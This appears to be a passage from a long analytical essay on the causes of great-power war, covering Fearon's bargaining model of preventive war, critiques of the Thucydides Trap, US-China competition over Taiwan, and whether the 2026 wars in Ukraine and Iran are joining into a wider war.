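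Fazal attributes much of this to a norm, a shared standard of acceptable behaviour. President Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's territory. Some governments follow the norm because they cannot imagine doing otherwise, and others because they want stable borders or fear punishment. The norm matters for great-power war because so many wars have been fought over land.

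Nuclear deterrence might stop the great powers from attacking one another, but it does not explain why nuclear powers have annexed so few neighbours too weak to retaliate. American power is a stronger rival explanation to the norm against annexation. The United States led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* says that American security commitments have historically upheld the ban. If governments have obeyed the norm mainly because they feared the United States, it will last only as long as Washington is willing to defend it.

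Events since 2022 have tested the norm against conquest. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's attempted annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and five voted against. In February 2025, a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity received 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. The two texts differed, so a country that supported only the first does not necessarily accept conquest now. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that outrage at the invasion has weakened, and cites Fazal's warning that many small violations could destroy the norm.

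The United States has since made territorial demands too. *US security guarantees became awkward* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in January 2026 President Trump was demanding that Denmark hand over Greenland and saying he would use tougher methods if diplomacy failed. Just Security points out that military action in Greenland would be a use of force against Denmark, a NATO ally, and that the UN Charter forbids even the threat of force. A threat damages the norm against conquest less than an annexation does, but it matters more when it comes from the country that used to enforce that norm.

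Russia has suffered heavy losses for the land it holds, which may deter other countries more than any vote at the United Nations. But it has kept fighting anyway, so Angell's argument still has the problem that showing conquest to be unprofitable does not stop a leader who wants the territory for other reasons.

Taiwan is a particularly hard case for the norm against conquest, because the norm protects states that other governments recognise, and only about a dozen recognise Taiwan. China says the island is already part of its territory, so it would not regard an invasion as conquest. Fazal finds that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had trade agreements with the colonial powers but no embassies from them were more likely to lose their independence than countries that had both.

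## Why shifts in power can lead states to fight

Trade, democracy and the norm against conquest give governments reasons to avoid war, but governments have always had a good reason to avoid it, because even the winner loses lives and wealth. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why states sometimes fight instead of making such a deal.

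Some scholars say wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them, or because each side expects to gain more than it loses. Both may be true, but like many familiar explanations, they don't show why two states would fight when both would do better to settle. Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others fight because the losses fall on soldiers and citizens. He sets those cases aside to ask whether rational leaders who bore all of a war's losses themselves would ever choose to fight.

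### The bargain that should beat war

Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over something they can divide, such as land or revenue, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of its value. In the version of the model used by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, A can expect p(1 − d) from a war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A will therefore accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will let A have any share up to

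1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is d, the value a war would destroy, because the two sides can share that value if they avoid fighting. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

When one side becomes stronger, the range moves but does not shrink. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. B has to give up much more than before, but it still does better by conceding than by fighting.

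The result assumes that leaders do not like gambling and would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have. The result also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, which seems wrong for a throne or a holy city. Fearon replies that states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on something else, and that they could even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts. Powell points out that whoever lost the draw might fight anyway. He therefore thinks the real difficulty with an indivisible prize is that nobody can enforce the agreement.

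### When the two sides expect different outcomes

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If d is still 0.2, and A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning while B thinks A has a 40 percent chance, A demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize and B offers at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. No division satisfies both, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the odds. When a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the range disappears only if A's estimate of its own chance is more than 25 percentage points higher than B's estimate of it.

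Two states that disagree this much could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and explaining how it plans to win might help the enemy stop it. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.4 but not which. A strong A will take no less than 0.56, and a weak A will settle for 0.32. If B offers 0.56, it avoids war and keeps 0.44. If it offers 0.32, it keeps 0.68 when A is weak, but when A is strong it faces a war worth only 0.24 to it. The low offer is better on average if B thinks A is at least 46 percent likely to be weak, so a rational B might accept a 54 percent chance of war. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would claim to be strong too.

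Whether negotiation can guarantee peace depends on which facts the two sides are hiding. In *Causes of War*, a survey of this research, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that if both sides know the odds and only the cost of fighting is secret, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If military strength is secret, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace.

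The historical evidence that secrets cause wars is weaker than the theoretical argument. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders should treat an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that the opponent is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. When leaders disagree about the odds of winning, poor judgment may be the cause more often than a lack of information.

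Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for the outbreak of war in 1939. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official could still argue that Hitler might stop once he had the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. Hitler then occupied the rest of the country, and the British became increasingly sure that he wanted more than they would concede. Powell points out that they went to war as they were becoming less uncertain, whereas in the usual models better information leads to a settlement. Long civil wars raise the same problem, because the two sides keep fighting even though, after a few years, each knows the other's strength quite well.

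### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

Two states that agree completely on each side's chance of winning a war can still face a commitment problem, in which a bargain better than war exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it. For great powers, the most important source of such problems is a power shift, a change in those chances over time. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is the stronger one.

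A bargaining model with two rounds, which Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI, shows simply why a shift in power can lead states to fight. In each round, the states bargain over a new prize worth 1. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes both prizes, and the war destroys a tenth of their value. The declining state would win a war 90 percent of the time in the first round but only 10 percent of the time in the second.

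If the declining state fights immediately, it can expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62. If it stays at peace, it can get at most the entire prize, or 1, in the first round. In the second round, the rising state could get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by fighting, so it will not accept less, which leaves at most 0.19 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.19 to the declining state, so it attacks. This would be a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

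Both states would do better than in a war if they agreed to give the declining state 0.85 in each round. The declining state would end up with 1.7 instead of 1.62, and the rising state would get 0.3 instead of 0.18. But in the second round the rising state would get only 0.15 under the deal and could get 0.81 by fighting. The declining state knows from the start that the rising state would then break the agreement.

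Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example is afraid of the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't need to fear a future attack. Neither side has to misread the other's intentions either, so better communication would not help.

With only two rounds, giving up the whole first prize is a very large concession. Powell considers states that bargain indefinitely and care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, so one round's concession matters little. He finds that the declining state is then sure to fight if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. The table shows how large the fall must be. Two states' estimates of the odds must differ by the same amount for their disagreement to remove the bargaining range.

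| Share of the prize that war destroys | Sudden fall in the chance of winning above which a state fights |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

The last row represents nuclear deterrence in this model. If a war would destroy at least half the value of what the two sides are fighting over, no shift in power can make it worth starting. But d is a share of the prize's value, and leaders who think defeat would end their rule may value the prize so highly that even a terrible war would destroy only a small share of that value. Leaders who expect the fighting to stay limited will also assume a small d, even if they are wrong.

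The fall also has to be sudden. If a state's chance of winning drops by 40 percentage points over twenty rounds, it loses only two points per round, and a small concession each time is enough to keep the peace even if war would destroy just 5 percent of the prize. Slow economic growth is therefore much less dangerous than a jump, such as a rival's first nuclear weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 had a similar purpose.

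### Germany, Finland and the value of striking first

Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 is the standard example of a preventive motive for war. Russia's army was growing, and German leaders expected it to become more dangerous every year. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia had an incentive to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. In his account, once Russia was stronger, Austria would have to give way and Russia would be tempted to take advantage.

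He does not think this fear caused the war on its own. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fight Russia before it was too late. The fear made them more willing to risk war, and other causes then helped bring it about. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went much further, claiming that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

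A large advantage in striking first creates a similar problem over a much shorter time. Suppose A and B are otherwise evenly matched, a war destroys 20 percent of the prize, and whichever side attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A now demands at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and B, which could also attack first, will concede at most 0.52. The bargaining range has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04. If the attacker won more than 62.5 percent of the time, any division would leave at least one side preferring to attack. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused a war. The European powers had the same railways and armies before July 1914 and were at peace with one another. He thinks a narrow range makes war more likely by leaving less room for the errors and bluffs of a crisis.

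States can also disagree about something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands mattered little to the Finns, but they believed Stalin would use the concession to press for more, so they refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after an English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, after which the Danes came back for more money.

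Gradual concessions can still keep the peace if each one changes the odds only slightly, because the weaker side never loses enough at once to make fighting worthwhile. They are more likely to fail when the land conceded includes a mountain pass or harbour that changes the odds all at once. Powell calculates that war is certain only if the jump is fairly large, and the formula used in the table also gives this minimum. A rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European monarchs did something like this when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains.

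### What the model leaves out

Fearon's model treats a war as a single random draw that permanently settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. They instead model war as a series of battles, with chances to settle along the way. If the declining state wins a few battles and then makes peace, its rival may start growing again, which recreates the original problem. Germany, for example, was defeated in 1918 but became a threat again within twenty years. A leader who expected that result would have less reason to start a preventive war.

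*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) makes a different criticism, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly chance. The case of China's first nuclear weapon supports this. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and the Soviet Union hinted at an attack several years later, in 1969. Both governments faced a large and fairly sudden power shift, and neither fought to prevent it. They may have expected a war to be too destructive, which the model allows for, but nobody could have measured d well enough to predict their decisions.

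The model is therefore more useful for ruling out bad explanations than for forecasting. Anyone who claims that a rising power makes war likely has to explain why the two states could not strike a bargain, and the older theories of rising powers mostly do not.

### Rising powers and great wars

The best known of these theories is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958. He thought a large gap in power keeps the peace, because the weaker state doesn't dare challenge the stronger one. War becomes likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order comes close to matching the state that leads it.

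In the bargaining model, equal strength is no more dangerous than any other balance, because the range of settlements both sides prefer to war is equally wide whatever their odds of winning. A rising state that holds less than it could win by fighting will demand more, and the leading state can concede it, as Britain did with the United States in the 1890s. Organski expected the challenger to start the war, but the model suggests that the attacker would be the declining state, which has a reason to fight before it weakens further. The First World War can support either theory, because Germany was gaining on Britain but expected to fall behind Russia.

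Theories of hegemonic cycles hold that these transitions follow a recurring pattern. Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that a leading state's costs of maintaining its position rise while its rivals catch up, until a great war decides who will lead next. George Modelski dated the start of global wars to 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914, which are 86 to 122 years apart. If the next gap fell within that range, the next war would begin between 2000 and 2036, and an average gap of 105 years would put it in 2019, so it would be about due.

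The regularity depends on which wars are counted. Modelski left out the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, and the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756. Adding those two makes the gaps range from 36 to 122 years, with no clear cycle. Even if everyone agreed on the list, four gaps would be a weak basis for a forecast. Clauset found that interstate wars since 1823 have broken out more or less at random, which doesn't support a timetable either.

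### Allison's sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison made the idea famous as the Thucydides Trap. The ancient Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made their war inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one; twelve of them ended in war.

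If war and peace were equally likely in each of Allison's sixteen cases, there would be only a 4 percent chance of twelve or more wars. But the calculation requires the cases to be a fair sample, and most of Allison's critics have attacked how he chose them.

Allison's Thucydides Trap project chooses its cases using terms it does not define precisely. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, notes that it does not specify how it measures power, how large a shift has to be or how quickly it must happen. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who tried to replicate the project found that it never formally defines "ruling" and "rising" powers, and that it relies on a single reference history to settle disagreements between historians. Steve Chan, writing for the Singapore institute RSIS (2019), observes that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs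 in the seventeenth century but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria. Prussia and Austria fought in 1866, so that omission lowers the share of cases that ended in war, which shows that the selection does not always help Allison's argument.

The count is sensitive to these choices. The project's website listed fourteen more cases that it might add, and by Hanania's count only seven of them ended in war. Including them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent. A fair coin flipped 30 times has a 10 percent chance of landing heads at least 19 times. Among the cases since the middle of the twentieth century, only one in seven led to war. If nuclear weapons or changed attitudes explain the difference, older cases such as those involving the Habsburgs are weak evidence about China.

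The file also has no comparison group. To show that a power shift makes war more likely, we would need to know how often pairs of great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when Europe's great powers fought constantly, such pairs may have fought nearly as often as pairs in which one was overtaking the other. Some cases also cover very long periods. The Habsburg-Ottoman case includes wars from 1526 to 1699, and most neighbouring great powers of that era would probably have fought at least once in 173 years. Hanania adds that Allison picked states that were already antagonists, which he compares to watching the most aggressive people in a bar and drawing conclusions about how often any two strong people fight.

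The individual cases do not always fit the mechanism either. If fear of a rising rival causes these wars, the ruling power should usually start them. Of the first three wars on the list, only one fits this pattern, in which France attacked the rising Habsburgs. Rising powers started the other two, when the Ottomans invaded Hungary and Sweden landed in Germany. Sweden's king did say that he was acting before the Habsburgs could threaten his country, so fear may have played a part there too, but it was the rising power's fear.

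The first case on the list, which ended without a war, is more useful than the total. In the 1490s Spain was challenging Portugal's lead in exploration, and both claimed the lands that Columbus had reached. In 1494 they signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the world outside Europe between them. The Belfer Center's account gives much of the credit to the threat that the pope would excommunicate a Catholic king who defied him. The bargaining model would predict this outcome, because a third party could punish whoever broke the deal, which is usually not the case between great powers.

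Allison agrees that sixteen cases are too few for a statistical law. According to the Belfer Center's page on his 2017 book, *Destined for War*, the point is to prevent the future, not to predict it. But he has also written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not. The critics' objections undermine this claim but leave open the weaker one that a power shift is dangerous. The bargaining model gives a better reason to believe the weaker claim than the sixteen cases do.

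Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that even in the war between Athens and Sparta, alliances were a more direct cause than the shift in power. He concludes that a war between the United States and China has become less likely because President Trump has loosened American alliances and China is reluctant to form binding ones. Looser alliances make it less likely that an ally will drag either country into a war, but they could also make attacking an ally more tempting, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

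### The United States and China

China's rise from the 1980s to about 2020 was very large but gradual, and gradual shifts in power are safer in the bargaining model. In that period, the United States never faced a sudden loss big enough to justify attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Both countries instead made many small adjustments, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

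China's rise may now have slowed. By World Bank figures, its economy reached about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 at market exchange rates, but had fallen below two-thirds by 2024. Part of the fall came from exchange rates and American inflation. After adjusting for prices in each country, China's economy has been larger than America's since the 2010s. Still, a shrinking workforce and a long property slump have led many economists to doubt that China will overtake the United States at market rates any time soon.

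Power transition theory implies that war becomes less likely when a challenger stops gaining, because the challenger never reaches the dangerous point. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley drew the opposite conclusion in *Danger Zone* (2022). They argue that a country is most likely to gamble on war when it has risen for a long time and begins to think it has peaked, and they cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. If they are right, the most dangerous years are the 2020s.

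In the bargaining model, either view can be correct, depending on what Chinese leaders expect next. Suppose they think they have a 50 percent chance of winning a war over Taiwan, and that the war would destroy 10 percent of what is at stake. If they expect their chance to stay at 50 percent, neither side has a preventive motive, and the slowdown has made war less likely. If they expect it to drop suddenly to 35 percent, they have a reason to fight now, because the fall of 15 points is larger than the 11 in the table. If they think the war would destroy 20 percent, the same fall does not give them a reason to fight. A gradual decline over ten or fifteen years would not give them one in either case.

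Economic figures are also a poor guide to the odds in a war over Taiwan, which depend more on missiles, ships and distance. China's military position around Taiwan can keep improving for years after its economy has stopped catching up. In that case China has a reason to wait, and Taiwan and the United States have the preventive motive. Leaders in Beijing and Washington could even both believe that time is against them, if Beijing looks at growth rates and Washington looks at shipyards. In the model, they would then have a disagreement about the odds as well as a commitment problem, which makes a settlement harder to find.

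Small adjustments are also difficult in the dispute over Taiwan, because governments cannot easily transfer sovereignty over an island a little at a time, as they can with changes to a tariff. Control of Taiwan would give China's navy open access to the Pacific, so a settlement might itself shift power, as Finland feared in 1939. The present arrangement, in which Taiwan governs itself without declaring independence, works partly because it leaves the island's status unresolved and requires no large concession from either side.

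In the model, the main danger for the two countries is sudden change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that advanced AI could produce such a change if a state expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from it. A Taiwanese declaration of independence would be another, because Beijing might conclude that its chance of getting the island was about to fall sharply. Both could happen much faster than economic growth has ever shifted power between great states.

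## How separate regional wars could join into a world war

The bargaining model explains why two states might fight, but a world war involves many more. Both world wars grew out of smaller ones. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. The Second combined a war in Asia, which began when Japan invaded China in 1937, with a war in Europe, which began when Germany attacked Poland in 1939. Each of these wars started with a great power attacking a weaker neighbour, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

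A war can widen because states have promised to defend an ally. It can also widen when one side attacks the routes or countries that supply its enemy, which may bring in the states whose ships or territory are hit. A third state may seize something it has long wanted while its rival is busy elsewhere. Two wars can also affect each other without new participants if both draw on the same limited stock of troops, ships or missiles.

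A made-up example shows how much such links could matter. Suppose wars in two regions each have a 1 percent chance of starting in a given year. If the wars are unrelated, the chance that both start that year is 1 in 10,000. If the start of either one raises the chance of the other to 10 percent, the chance of both is about 1 in 500, or twenty times higher.

Regional wars could still join into a world war even if, as Clauset found, wars break out more or less at random. When a state joins a war already under way, the Correlates of War dataset records a new participant rather than a new war. It lists Japan's war with China separately until December 1941 and treats the later fighting as part of the Second World War. If wars spread in this way, the effect would appear mostly in the data on their size, and much less in the data on when they begin.

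### July and August 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and a week later five of the eight great powers were at war. Alliances only partly explain why the war spread. France and Russia had promised to defend each other against Germany, but no treaty obliged Russia to fight for Serbia, and Britain had made no binding promise to France. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral on the grounds that they had started the war, and in 1915 it joined the other side.

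Germany's war plan did as much as any treaty to widen the war. German generals expected Russia to need weeks to assemble its army, so they planned to defeat France first by marching through Belgium. A dispute over Serbia therefore led Germany to invade Belgium, which had no part in it. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 and declared war on 4 August 1914, though several ministers were at least as worried about a German victory over France.

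Alliance promises are generally a poor guide to who will fight. The political scientists Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann estimated in 2018 that states had kept their alliance promises about half the time when a war required it, and only 22 percent of the time after 1945. But aggressors probably avoid countries whose allies look reliable, so the promises tested in war are mostly the weaker ones.

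The fighting soon affected trade as well. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables on 5 August, and later that month it began stopping neutral ships whose cargoes might reach Germany through Dutch ports. Germany eventually responded with submarine attacks on ships bound for Britain, and these attacks were the main reason the United States entered the war in 1917.

Japan joined mainly for what it could gain. Britain had asked its Japanese ally for help hunting German ships, a much smaller commitment than going to war. But Germany could not defend its Asian possessions, so Japan declared war on 23 August. By November it had taken a German-held port in China and Germany's islands in the North Pacific.

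In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany each took troops from one front to reinforce another. Austria-Hungary sent its Second Army against Serbia, then moved most of it to face Russia, where it arrived too late for the first battles. In late August Germany took two corps from its advance on Paris to stop a Russian invasion of East Prussia. The Germans there won before the corps arrived, and the army in France fought without them at the Marne in September, where its advance failed.

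### How the Asian and European wars joined

In 1937 the two sides of the Second World War had not yet formed. When Japan began its full-scale invasion of China that July, German officers were advising the Chinese army and German firms were selling it weapons. Hitler withdrew the advisers only in 1938, after deciding that Japan would be the more useful partner.

Germany's victories in Europe then gave Japan an opportunity. France and the Netherlands fell in mid-1940, leaving their Asian colonies poorly defended. In September Japan sent troops into northern French Indochina, partly to close a railway that carried supplies to China. It occupied the south in July 1941, and the United States responded with the oil embargo that Copeland uses as his main case. The nearest large source of oil was the Dutch East Indies, but Japanese planners thought they could not safely seize it while American forces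 could attack their ships from the Philippines. Japan therefore went to war with the United States as well, attacking Pearl Harbor about fifteen months after its troops first entered Indochina.

Britain and the United States also had too few ships for two oceans. Britain had planned to send its main fleet to Singapore if Japan threatened, but by 1941 most of that fleet was busy with Germany and Italy. Britain sent two large warships instead, and Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December. Earlier that year the United States had moved about a quarter of its Pacific Fleet to the Atlantic.

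Hitler declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, although Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan did not oblige him to. The alliance applied only if an outside power attacked one of the three. American warships were already fighting German submarines in the Atlantic, and Hitler expected Japan to keep the Americans busy.

Even then, Japan and the Soviet Union stayed at peace until August 1945, though each was allied with the other's enemies. Soviet ships carried about half of America's wartime aid to the Soviet Union across the Pacific to Vladivostok, and Japan let most of them pass. Japan could have helped Germany by sinking them, but it did not want another enemy. States can therefore tolerate a good deal of help to the other side when stopping it would mean a larger war.

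### The rise in conflicts between states

Many people suspect that today's wars are starting to join up too, and the latest count of conflicts seems to support them. *UCDP* (2026), a release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports that the number of conflicts between states doubled two years in a row, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the 2024 figure at four. The Uppsala program also counted 65 conflicts in 2025 involving at least one state. Both 2025 totals are the highest since its records begin in 1946.

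These figures include some very small conflicts. UCDP counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, including civilians killed in the fighting, and calls it a war at 1,000. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts were wars by this definition. Even the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union would easily pass the lower threshold.

Four of the eight conflicts also belong to a single regional crisis. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists Israel's conflicts with Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the conflict between Yemen's Houthi movement and the United States and Britain. The two involving Yemen apparently count as conflicts between states because Uppsala treats whoever controls the capital as the government, and the Houthis control Yemen's. The other four are between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Thailand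 and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. None of the eight is mainly between great powers, even by *Military Strategy Magazine*'s long list of great powers.

The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths that year. The other 64 conflicts together killed about 58,000. The total of roughly 153,000 is between 5 and 6 percent of the Second World War's average of 2.8 million battle deaths a year.

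If Braumoeller is right about escalation, the increase in conflicts still matters because it gives more chances for one to grow. Rustad also worries about the connections between conflicts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II* quotes her as saying that overlapping fronts and regional spillover significantly increase the risk of wider regional wars.

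### Links between the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The most important of these connections is probably between the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them, and several of those states then attacked Iran. They were drawn into the war because they hosted the bases, much as Belgium was drawn into war in 1914 because it lay on Germany's route to Paris.

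Iran was already supplying Russia's war in Ukraine. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Attacks Iranian Arms Shipments on the Caspian Sea*, Iran's main military exports to Russia before 2026 were artillery shells and thousands of Shahed-136 attack drones. Russia now builds its own version of the drone, so it needs Iran less than it did in 2022. Still, Iranian shipments have continued during the war in the Gulf, because Iran needs the money.

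In July 2026 Ukraine attacked that supply route with drones, hitting several ships in the Caspian Sea, including an Iranian cargo vessel and a Russian warship. The Indian Express' *Iran accuses Ukraine of deadly attack on its ship in Caspian Sea* (2026) reports that the Iranian government said a sailor had died, promised to respond, and insisted that it had stayed out of Russia's war. The Maritime Executive judged from video of the attack that the Iranian ship was carrying explosives. Eckel's *Ukraine Hits At Iran In The Caspian Sea* explains that Ukraine considers such ships fair targets because of the damage Iranian-designed drones have done to its forces.

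President Zelensky also accused Russia of giving Iran satellite images to help aim its strikes. He said Ukraine had recorded Russian satellite surveillance of the Gulf states and American military sites since the beginning of July. If his accusation is true, Russia was helping Iran against the United States roughly as the United States had helped Ukraine against Russia since 2022, by sharing intelligence. But Zelensky had a motive to present Russia as America's enemy, and Russia's help seems to have been limited. The Insider's *Зеленский заявил об ударах по судам в Каспийском море*, a Russian-language report on the strike, says that no Russian arms deliveries to Iran were known.

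Both wars also use up the same air-defence missiles. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) cites a US Army report that calls Iran's opening attack the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces shot down most of the missiles and drones. The manufacturer delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and defenders often fire two at each ballistic missile, so a year's output might stop about 300 missiles. Interceptors that the United States fires or holds in reserve in the Gulf cannot protect Kyiv. *Зимата е тук*, a Bulgarian news review, quotes Zelensky on 30 November saying Ukraine was "very much counting on" American and European interceptors to get through Russia's winter attacks.

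Russia also gains from the Iran war through higher oil prices. Attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz have kept prices more than 30 percent above their pre-war level, and Russia pays for much of its own war by selling oil.

### The two wars in December 2026

Neither war was close to a settlement in early December 2026. Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. Its spring offensive had failed, and Ukraine had retaken some land, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*. Zelensky was willing to accept a ceasefire along the current front line, which he called a "very big compromise" (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*). On 4 December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on a common position for talks with Russia. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had questioned whether Russia was serious about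 negotiating but intended to continue the talks (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

In the Gulf, a ceasefire had collapsed in July. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Iran would not reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the other side met seven conditions, and that the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and had turned back at least 163 vessels. President Trump said he no longer needed a deal, and that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. The fighting had also spread to Saudi Arabia. *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, AVDD's roundup of media reports, describes a Houthi strike on a tower in Riyadh's financial district on 24 November, the second within a week.

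### Whether a third world war has begun

The Week's *How would we know if World War Three was upon us?* (2024) notes in a July 2026 update that Zelensky thinks the Third World War has already begun. The historian Hal Brands is more cautious. He sees the crises in Europe, the Middle East and East Asia as connected, because Russia, Iran, China and North Korea help one another and one's success encourages the others. He compares these crises to the separate regional conflicts of the 1930s that later merged. The political scientist Paul Poast replies that Russia and the United States still avoid shooting at each other.

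The table applies the earlier definition of a world war part by part.

| War | Great powers fight each other directly | Several regions | Fronts affect one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, from December 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wars in Ukraine and Iran, taken together | No | Yes | To some extent |
| Hypothetical war between the United States and China, only around Taiwan | Yes | No | No second front |

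Brands is right that the wars affect each other, but by Poast's definition they are not a third world war. The present most resembles 1937 or 1938, not 1941, because by 1941 great powers were already fighting each other in Europe.

Zelensky's claim is easier to defend using *Military Strategy Magazine*'s list, under which the American war with Iran is a great-power war. But defending it would still require showing that the fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf is part of one war, which is difficult because the sides do not match. The United States is at war with one of Russia's partners, but LBC reports that Trump has called President Putin a "friend" and demanded that European leaders stop arming Ukraine. In January 2025 Russia and Iran signed a treaty in which each promised not to help a country that attacked the other, but neither promised to fight for the other.

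A single exchange of fire between great powers would not necessarily start a world war either. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea in the early 1950s, and both governments kept quiet about it to avoid a larger war. Secrecy would be harder today because satellites and mobile phones record so much, but leaders could still choose to treat a clash as an accident.

A clash between great powers could start in many ways. The Institute for the Study of War finds in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* (Noonan, 2026) that the Kremlin has publicly accepted the risk that its strikes on Ukraine will endanger foreign diplomatic missions. A missile that killed American diplomats in Kyiv would put Trump under pressure to respond. The blockade of Iran creates a similar risk with China, which bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war. So far China has not used its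 navy to challenge the blockade, and some of its trade with Iran can go overland, where American warships cannot stop it.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be the most direct route to a war between great powers, because American and Chinese forces could be fighting each other within hours. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2025 gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least an even chance in 2026, though a crisis is much less than a war. They gave at least even odds to 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios, according to the Council's *Five Takeaways From CFR’s 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*.

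No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires it to supply defensive weapons and keep the ability to resist an attack, but leaves the decision to fight to the president and Congress. The United States does have defence treaties with Japan and the Philippines, and in a war over Taiwan American forces would probably operate from bases in both. China would face a choice like Germany's in 1914. If it left the bases alone, American aircraft could fly from them to sink its invasion fleet. If it attacked them at the start, it would start a war with the United States before knowing whether the president would have fought for Taiwan, and would probably bring in Japan too.

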